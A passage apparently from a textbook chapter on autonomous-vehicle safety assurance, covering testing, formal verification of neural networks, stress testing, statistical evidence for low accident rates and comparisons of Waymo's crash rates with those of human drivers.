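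Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a pretrained foundation model should not control the vehicle directly. The model would instead help build an explicit description of the scene, including anything it cannot identify, for other software to check. They would also keep a verified controller as the fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. Their proposal is a research agenda, and a wrong description could still cause errors in every check that relies on it, but the safety argument would not depend on data that nobody can inspect. For the shuttle, the company could let a pretrained model plan the route around a parked lorry while a separate obstacle detector controls the emergency brake. That detector would have its own sensor and use either known training data or none.

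## Testing and verifying before release

Training ends with a model that does well on its developers' data. The team must then check whether the model meets its requirements on other data, and whether the whole vehicle is safe with the model in it. Tests of the model alone come first because they are the cheapest, and trials on public roads come last.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
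|---|---|---|
| Tests on verification data | How often the model is wrong in each condition | Conditions missing from the data |
| Deliberate attacks | That a small change to the input causes an error | Whether such a change exists, if the attack fails |
| Formal verification | That no input in a defined set breaks a stated rule | Inputs outside the set, and rules nobody can state |
| Simulation | How the whole system behaves in thousands of situations | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
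| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real computer responds correctly and in time | Whether real sensors would deliver the same data |
| Closed course | Real sensing, steering and braking | Most rare combinations of events |
| Supervised road trials | Problems that nobody thought of | The rate of rare accidents |

### Results for each condition

An overall score can hide a weak condition, so the team reports the detector's results for each condition separately.

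*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and keeps a separate estimate for each. The estimate includes an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (n + 2) after n observations, so it is 10 per cent after 18 observations and 1 per cent after 198. The method weights the situations by how often each occurs. When applied to a road-user detector, it revealed gaps in the data and conditions in which the detector performed poorly, which a single failure rate had hidden. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. If a team defines situations too broadly, the estimates will hide differences again, but very narrow situations will each have too little data.

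A team can also make one condition steadily worse until the model fails. Paterson and colleagues do this with simulated fog, aiming to show that their stop-sign detector performs at least as well as a highly competent human driver. In their illustration, the detector falls below its required score once the fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. The team would still have to convert this value to metres of visibility before comparing it with fog on real roads.

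### Random noise and deliberate attacks

A model that tolerates random noise may still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Suppose a detector's score depends on 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one brightness level moves the score by 0.01. If noise changes every pixel by one level at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 1. An attacker who picks the worst direction for each pixel moves it by 100.

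Testers often look for such changes with a method called projected gradient descent. They calculate which way to alter each pixel to make the output worse, change it slightly in that direction, and bring any pixel that has changed too much back to the permitted limit. They repeat this many times from different starting points.

A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the testers missed a change that would have worked. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes networks whose designers hid errors where this kind of attack is unlikely to find them.

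The shuttle team's hazard analysis assumed an attacker at the roadside, who can't adjust individual pixels in the camera's image but can put up stickers and posters or shine a laser pointer at the camera. The team should therefore also test these attacks, filming printed stickers and posters from different distances.

### What a formal verifier proves

A formal verifier analyzes every input in a defined set at once. It proves that the network satisfies a rule for all of them, finds an input for which the network violates the rule, or runs out of time.

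Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each a sensor reading between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

The vehicle brakes if y is above 0, and the team wants to prove that it brakes for every possible pair of readings. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could have and passes these limits to the next layer.

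| Range of x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | Lowest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.1 |

The lower bound in the first row, −0.4, is below 0, so it doesn't prove that the vehicle always brakes. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1. Splitting the range of x₁ in half reduces this error enough to show that y is at least 0.1 in both halves, so the vehicle always brakes.

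The best current tools work in a similar way but use tighter bounds, which account for how each neuron depends on the inputs. They split the problem into cases wherever the bounds are inconclusive, but there can be too many cases to check. Each neuron of this type has an output that is either zero or positive, so a network with 300 of them could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

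The ACAS Xu networks, which advise uncrewed aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, became the standard test for these tools. There are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five possible pieces of advice. The 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, listed ten properties that the networks should have. One is that a network must not indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

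Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now settle all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

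Other networks in the 2026 competition were much larger.

| Network | What the tools tried to prove | Result of the overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when one, some or all pixels change within set limits | Proved 18 of 18 |
| A simplified YOLO object detector for images 52 pixels square | At least one box still finds the object after small changes | Proved 66 of 72 |
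| Two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | Proved 123 of 200 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label stays the same after changes of several sizes | Proved none, found counterexamples to 36 of 45 |

The type of network evidently matters as well as its size, because the transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters. Transformers, on which most large language models are built, contain operations that are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The checks' designers also warn that the checks may not expose false proofs.

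The traffic-sign results show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. One of the three classifiers identified 96 per cent of German signs correctly, but no tool could prove any robustness property for any of them.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. One classifier in the competition correctly labels 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs, and verifiers can prove that 66 per cent stay correctly labelled under very small changes. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large correctly labels only 57 per cent, and verifiers can prove that 35 per cent stay correctly labelled.

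Verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample they reported, though the winner did so only once. Many also treat arithmetic as exact, but real processors round, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the vehicle. A team should run two independently written verifiers and leave a margin for rounding. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

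### Rules that nobody can write down

A proof covers only properties that can be stated precisely. Engineers can state such properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, such as distance and speed. Nobody can write a formula for all images that contain a pedestrian, so verifiers usually start with one photograph and prove that small changes to its pixels do not alter the system's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian standing a metre to the left, and if the original answer was wrong, it shows only that the system gives the same wrong answer for the slightly changed images.

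One way round this is to describe the images with another network. In another set of checks in the 2026 competition, a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers: the distance and four values for the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every image in a range. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 checks, refuted 12 and left one unresolved. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, which may not include fog or graffiti.

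Zheng and colleagues add that proving a property of a model is useful only if someone has linked that property to a requirement of the whole system. Formal verification is therefore most valuable for small networks with measured inputs. It can supplement tests of the shuttle's detector but not replace them.

### Driving in simulated traffic

In scenario-based simulation, the team tests the driving software in situations that would be slow or dangerous to stage. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 basic skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in.

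For that skill, they took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and worked out how hard a car would have to brake in each possible case. They left out trivial cases and those no human driver could have handled, then chose 36 of the rest, favoring difficult ones. They ran each case three times, because the software does not always behave the same way, and counted any collision as a failure.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79 per cent of the tests in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Passing did not always mean driving well, because the system overreacted to most of the cars that cut in.

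Liu and colleagues also let Autoware drive whole trips in simulated traffic and estimated that it would crash roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. During these trips, the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a problem that no scenario had targeted and that its developers then fixed. The tests covered only daytime driving in good weather at up to 30 mph, and Autoware is less capable than commercial systems, so the crash rate is a poor guide to how often a driverless taxi would crash.

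### Adding the real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the vehicle's real computer to a simulator that supplies its sensor data and receives its commands. The test exposes delays and overloads. Suppose the detector takes 50 milliseconds per frame on a developer's workstation but 250 milliseconds on the shuttle's computer when that computer is hot. At 10 metres per second, the shuttle would travel 2 metres further before reacting.

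On a closed course, the team can use the real brakes and sensors, with dummies for pedestrians and sprinklers for rain. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a track with simulation by having a real car respond to virtual traffic on an empty road. This tests the car's decisions and braking without endangering anyone, but not how well its sensors detect other vehicles, because virtual cars reflect no light.

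Road trials come last because they expose the public to the system. A team can begin in "shadow mode", in which a person drives while the software runs without controlling anything, and compare the software's decisions with the driver's. Shadow mode can't show how other road users would react to the software's driving. When the software takes control, the supervisor needs enough time to step in. The shuttle's attendant would have 1.25 seconds, which is often not enough, so the team should have evidence from earlier tests that the attendant will rarely need to.

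### Searching for failures

Most simulated driving is uneventful. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe how the rarity of dangerous events makes both training and testing harder. Adaptive stress testing addresses this problem by training a second AI to find the most likely way to make the system fail. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

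Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial system for driverless trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck:

1. At each moment, the testing AI adds an error to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is.
2. It earns a better score for errors that the assumed sensor noise makes more likely.
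3. If the run ends without a collision, it receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance the truck kept.
4. It adjusts its choices and tries again.

They compared this with random noise and with a second search method, which trains a diffusion model (the type of network behind many image generators) to produce dangerous noise patterns. Both search methods had 1,000 training runs before the test.

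| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The testing AI was trying to cause crashes, so the 94.6 per cent is not a crash rate. The noise it used was also much less likely than the diffusion model's, and the failures it found tended to follow one pattern. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had already reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to repeat itself and to find unavoidable crashes. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the score.

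The diffusion model found nine collisions. In four, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough, so the truck's developers could learn only from the other five. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest errors that a sensor specification might allow, rather than measuring a real sensor's noise, so a better sensor might never cause these crashes. This kind of search gives developers faults to investigate, but not the probability of an accident.

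### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Importance sampling can estimate that probability. The tester makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of a trip x and q(x) its probability in the simulation, then

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the trips that end in a crash,

where n is the number of simulated trips.

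Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly on one trip in 100,000, and the shuttle hits one in ten of those pedestrians. The true rate is one crash in a million trips. The tester makes a pedestrian step out on half of the simulated trips. In 1,000 trips, a pedestrian steps out about 500 times and the shuttle crashes about 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million trips for the same precision.

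Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments and reported these savings.

| Test | Ordinary tests needed | Tests with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
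| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These figures are for an estimate within 30 per cent of the crash rate, at 90 per cent confidence, and count only tests run after the traffic had learned its behaviour. They also assume that the model of ordinary traffic, which supplies p(x), is accurate. If pedestrians really step out once in 20,000 trips, the estimate in the example is five times too low. The simulation must also be able to produce every kind of trip that could end in a crash. If the shuttle also hits cyclists who emerge from behind vans, but the simulation has no such cyclists, the estimate omits those crashes. Feng and colleagues varied only traffic and road layout, so their figures exclude crashes caused by fog or a dirty lens.

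*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) warns that learning which events to exaggerate may never settle on a good answer, and that the error in the resulting estimate can be arbitrarily large. Feng and colleagues saw a version of this problem when one of their training methods produced crash rates that were too low. They could tell because they had also run 234 million ordinary simulations. A team without such a check should at least compare the learned method with ordinary simulation on a deliberately weakened system, one that crashes often enough for ordinary simulation to measure the rate.

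### When the simulator is wrong

A team checks a simulator in parts and then as a whole. The team compares simulated and real braking distances, and runs the detector on matching real and simulated scenes to see whether it makes the same mistakes in both. It then repeats a sample of scenarios on a track, including some the simulator predicted would be close calls.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the developers adjust the rates of human error in the simulation to bring its crashes into line with real ones, so the match mainly shows that the adjustment worked. The evidence would be stronger if the simulator also predicted the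 crashes in a town whose records were not used in the adjustment.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in how simulated dangerous scenes represent people's behavior, vehicles' movement and the frequency of each situation. Any of these three biases can lead developers to make the shuttle too cautious or not cautious enough. For example, if simulated drivers swerve in ways no human would, developers may make the shuttle so cautious that it brakes needlessly on real roads.

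A simulator that overestimates safety is more dangerous than one that underestimates it. Suppose the simulator assumes that the shuttle always brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but tests on a wet track show only 3. From 10 metres per second, the shuttle needs 16.7 metres to stop, not 12.5. The team has to correct the simulator and rerun every wet-road test that the shuttle passed with less than about 4 metres to spare, because those results are now in doubt. To find those tests, the team needs a record of which simulator version produced each result.

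### The code around the model

Ordinary code prepares the camera image, tracks objects from frame to frame, runs the monitor and commands the brakes. Errors in this code can make the system fail even when the model is good. If the code swaps the red and blue values in each image, the detector receives blue stop signs. In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the tracking software kept discarding her earlier positions.

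Engineers can test this code by conventional means. For the most critical parts, they can also write a mathematical proof and have a program check it line by line. For the shuttle, they might prove that the decision module always commands the brakes when the distance to an obstacle falls below the stopping distance. Such proofs have taken too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

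AI tools that write proofs could make proofs much less work to produce. A mistake by the AI matters less here than elsewhere, because the checking program rejects a faulty proof whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Engineers still have to state what the code should do, and a proof based on the wrong stopping distance would pass the check. But if proofs become easy to produce, a team has little excuse for leaving its monitor and fallback unproved, and its engineers can spend their time reviewing the specification.

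AI-written code without such a proof needs the usual scrutiny. In two months, two researchers used an AI coding tool to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. Unlike the winner, it gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition, but that doesn't prove its code is correct.

### When testing is sufficient

The team should write its stopping rule before the tests begin, or it may be tempted to stop at the first good result. Paterson and colleagues require evidence that the model meets its requirements, that the test data and equipment represent real use, and that any formally proven property expresses what the requirement was meant to achieve. For the shuttle, a full rule could be that testing is sufficient only when all of these are true:

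1. The finished detector meets each requirement in each condition of the operational design domain, on data its developers never saw. The whole margin of error lies within the limit, not just the measured rate.
2. The simulator has predicted the results of track tests to within a margin agreed beforehand.
3. The team has fixed, or designed a protection against, every dangerous failure it has found, and a further search of agreed length has found no new kind.
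4. The complete software, including the monitor and fallback, has passed on the shuttle's own computer and in the real vehicle.
5. Nobody has changed the model, the code or the hardware since, unless the team has repeated the tests that the change could affect.

Meeting the third condition does not prove that no failures remain, so the team also needs a statistical estimate of how often the shuttle could still cause harm. If the detector fails the first condition only in heavy rain, the company can either improve the detector or, provided the shuttle can recognise heavy rain and stop safely, exclude it from the operational design domain. An approaching launch date does not justify relaxing any of the five conditions.

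## Calculating how much evidence a low accident rate needs

A shuttle that has never hurt anybody may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough for an injury to be likely. The team therefore has to work out how far it must drive without hurting anybody before its record supports a particular accident rate.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, such as one approach to a stop sign, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants enough trials that a system this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

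(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

To claim a failure rate below p with 95 per cent confidence, a team needs about 3/p trials without a failure. This figure approximates ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) when p is small, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A car misses at most one stop sign in 5,000 | 15,000 signs | 300,000 miles, at 50 signs per 1,000 miles |
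| The shuttles cause at most one death per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 150 years for 50 shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year |
| Driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than American traffic does now | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| An aircraft has at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |

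The figure for American roads comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that driverless cars are safe enough. The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A company would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate, within 20 per cent, a death rate like today's, and that would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because people report 77 per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without one would be enough.

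Aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions more than two decades earlier, as Ladkin (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Aircraft makers combine evidence about separate parts instead of trying to prove a rate of one in a billion by flying, and the shuttle's team can do some of this too. In the earlier example, the detector failed once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed 1 per cent of those failures, for a combined rate of one in a million hours. Testing that rate directly would take 3 million hours. Testing the detector alone takes 30,000 hours, and testing the monitor takes 300 detector failures, all of which it must catch. But the detector would need 3 million hours on the road to produce 300 failures, so the team has to provoke them on a test track. This works only if the provoked failures resemble natural ones,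 including those that blind both the detector and the monitor.

Each failure during the test raises the total number of trials needed, to about 4.7/p after one failure and about 6.3/p after two. The stopping rule should therefore include the number of failures allowed, because extending the test after every failure gives an unsafe system several chances to pass.

The trials must also resemble service, so passing one stop sign 15,000 times would show very little about other signs.

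### Testing every condition separately

The stop-sign detector has to find signs in 95 per cent of frames. Under the exact formula, showing that it misses fewer than 5 per cent requires 59 images without a miss. The detector's robustness table has 1,728 combinations of conditions, so showing this for each one takes 59 × 1,728 = 101,952 images. That is more than the 100,000 images in the developers' data set, most of which they have already used for training.

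Even a good detector that missed only 1 per cent of signs would fail this test in about 45 per cent of the combinations, because it would miss at least one sign in each of them. Allowing one miss per combination reduces this problem but raises the number of images needed for each combination from 59 to 93. A detector that missed exactly 5 per cent of signs in every combination would pass the original test by chance in about 84 of them.

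The team would need about 26 million images to show that the miss rate is below one in 5,000 in every combination of conditions. It therefore has to group similar conditions and justify the grouping, or also use other kinds of evidence.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the team knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates those probabilities with the test results. Choosing the prior is difficult, and when the test produces no failures, an optimistic assumption in the prior can largely determine the result.

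With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior, only a statement that the evidence can justify, such as "90 per cent confidence that the car meets its design goal". The method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits the statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to Kalra and Paddock's example. The design goal was a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, but the claim to be supported was only that the car was at least as safe as they are.

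The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary car designs, each backed by the same earlier evidence.

| Type of design | Number before the test | Deaths per 100 million miles | Number with no deaths in 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the goal | 900 | 0.0109 | 893 |
| Just fails to match human drivers | 100 | 1.09 | 47 |

Of the 940 designs that finish the test without a death, 893 are good, which is 95 per cent. The car therefore needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. This calculation pessimistically assumes that all the bad designs only just fall short of the claim. Much worse designs would probably kill somebody during the test and so fail it.

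With only 10 per cent initial confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, so the method reduces the driving needed only if the assessor initially thinks the car is at least about as likely as not to meet the goal. With 90 per cent initial confidence, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the ordinary rule. After a death, the most pessimistic prior is one in which the good designs are almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence of a bad design.

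Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulation and from simple, verified safety functions that back up the learned ones. A review of ways to shorten road testing, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. Both positions are reasonable. The 206 million miles saved in the example come entirely from the 90 per cent initial confidence, so a team should use that figure only if it can defend it to a sceptical assessor.

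### Combining estimates for different conditions

CUBICS makes a separate estimate for each situation, then combines the estimates, weighting each by its situation's share of driving. Herd and colleagues tried it on a detector that had found 65 per cent of 24,650 people in road images, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation's results, so that a few results cannot produce an estimate of 0 or 100 per cent. Its estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is therefore 6 out of 24, or 25 per cent.

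The weighted total was also 65 per cent, as expected when the weights come from the same images. But its measure of uncertainty was 21 times as large as that of the simple average, because there was little data on the rarer situations.

The weights matter more when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the shuttle has passed 99,000 stop signs in dry weather and 1,000 in rain without missing any. With that mix, the zero-failure rule limits the miss rate to about one sign in 33,000. The company then moves the shuttle to a town where it meets 20 per cent of its signs in rain. In the worst case that still fits the record, every miss happens in rain, at a rate of up to 3 in 1,000. The new limit is

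0.2 × 0.003 = 0.0006, or one sign in about 1,700.

Another 19,000 signs in rain, with no misses, would restore the original limit, but no amount of extra driving in dry weather would. The calculation also covers only conditions that somebody has listed.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to measure some accident rates directly. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a company study, examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 79 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The largest reduction was at intersections, where they had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. None of the 11 crash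 types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

The record has since grown nearly fivefold. Waymo reported 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026, and its latest figures cover 271.3 million through June.

| Crashes in which | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
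| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The results have changed little as the mileage has grown. In a March update covering 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) also reported reductions of 82 per cent for injuries and 92 per cent for serious injuries and deaths. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, 88 of which caused injuries, compared with about 169 for human drivers over the same distance.

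*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. It counted only crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

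| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo's crash rate was 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, with a margin of error from about 4 to 58 per cent lower. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But the Austin figure is based on only two crashes in little more than half a million miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

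### Matching the human drivers

These comparisons depend on the benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions. Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles or none. Waymo calculates its benchmark from crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. IIHS uses the average for the whole urban area. Crash rates are higher late at night, but neither study can adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

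The choice of benchmark makes a big difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. American drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo counts every 100 reported crashes as about 147. That explains less than a third of the fivefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since the IIHS average includes quieter, safer suburbs. If Waymo's cars mostly drove in the dense centre, IIHS underestimated their advantage. Waymo's benchmark is more relevant to those streets, but it relies more on the company's own adjustments.

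Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. Companies had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of them, including 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The crash reports support these judgements, as they mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes rated clearly reportable and 16 per cent of those rated not reportable.

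The two studies are only partly independent, because IIHS also relied on Waymo's crash reports and published mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

About half of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. This can explain some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it, because crashes in which an airbag went off fell by as much, and those do not depend on whether anyone was in the Waymo. A fairer objection is that both studies use the average driver as the benchmark. The results show that Waymo's cars do better than current traffic in these cities, but neither study compares them with the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules.

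### Why the record says less about deaths

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the period that IIHS studied. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes in 50 million miles.

At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately. Its figures imply about three crashes in the combined category, compared with 58 for human drivers, so at most three of the crashes it counts were fatal. If all three were, the evidence would be weak, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. If at most one was fatal, such a fleet's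 chance of having so few would be below 2 per cent.

The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful prior evidence, but it covers only crashes that human drivers caused. A driverless car may also kill people in ways a human driver would not, as the Cruise robotaxi nearly did when it dragged a pedestrian.

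### Do miles driven by old software count?

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests must use the same version of the software that the reliability claim is about. On this strict view, only the miles driven by the current version are evidence of its safety. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so a version with an excellent record could be followed by a dangerous one.

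Waymo combines the data from all versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting the data would leave too little for firm conclusions, and that most of it comes from recent driving. It also points out that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' systems when they study technology such as automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons to use the combined data to estimate how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but they don't justify using it to judge whether a new release is safe. Waymo doesn't use it that way, and says it evaluates each release separately before putting it on the road.

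The two sides disagree less about injuries than it might seem, because Waymo now drives so much. Subtracting its March totals from its June totals gives about 27 injury crashes in 51 million miles, compared with roughly 160 expected for human drivers. Three months of recent driving is enough to show a large reduction in injuries, even without data from older software, but far too little to show anything about deaths. An average can also hide a new defect that appears only in rare conditions, such as the flooded lanes that led to one of Waymo's recalls.

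For deaths, a company has to carry some evidence forward from the old version, and Zhao and colleagues show how much this depends on confidence in the change. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles from the earlier example. To support the same claim, the new version must then drive the distance shown below, also without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
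|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of just 1 per cent requires 19 million miles of driving. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles a new car would need to meet the same claim from scratch. This is because the calculation for the new car starts with 90 per cent confidence that it meets a very demanding goal, whereas this version has only an 80 per cent chance of being no worse than its predecessor. If the company has direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, it should use that as well.

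Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also count part of the old evidence rather than all or none of it. They studied a car that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter driving eventually stops helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. They leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder to judge, because a company can compare the weather in two seasons more easily than the behaviour of two networks.

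The argument matters most for small fleets. The shuttle company's 50 vehicles run 200,000 hours a year, so if it retrains the detector every three months, each version gets 50,000 hours. Even with no failures, that is enough to show only that the failure rate is below about one in 17,000 hours. The company could retrain less often, or it could leave the emergency brake and its separate obstacle sensor unchanged when it retrains the detector. Evidence about the unchanged brake would build up across versions, but the company would still have to check that the new detector doesn't make mistakes that the brake is less able to catch.

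## Building the safety case and having it challenged

By this stage a team has a hazard analysis, requirements, test reports and an estimate of how often the system could cause harm. Somebody still has to show that these documents together justify releasing the system. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

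### Claims, arguments and evidence

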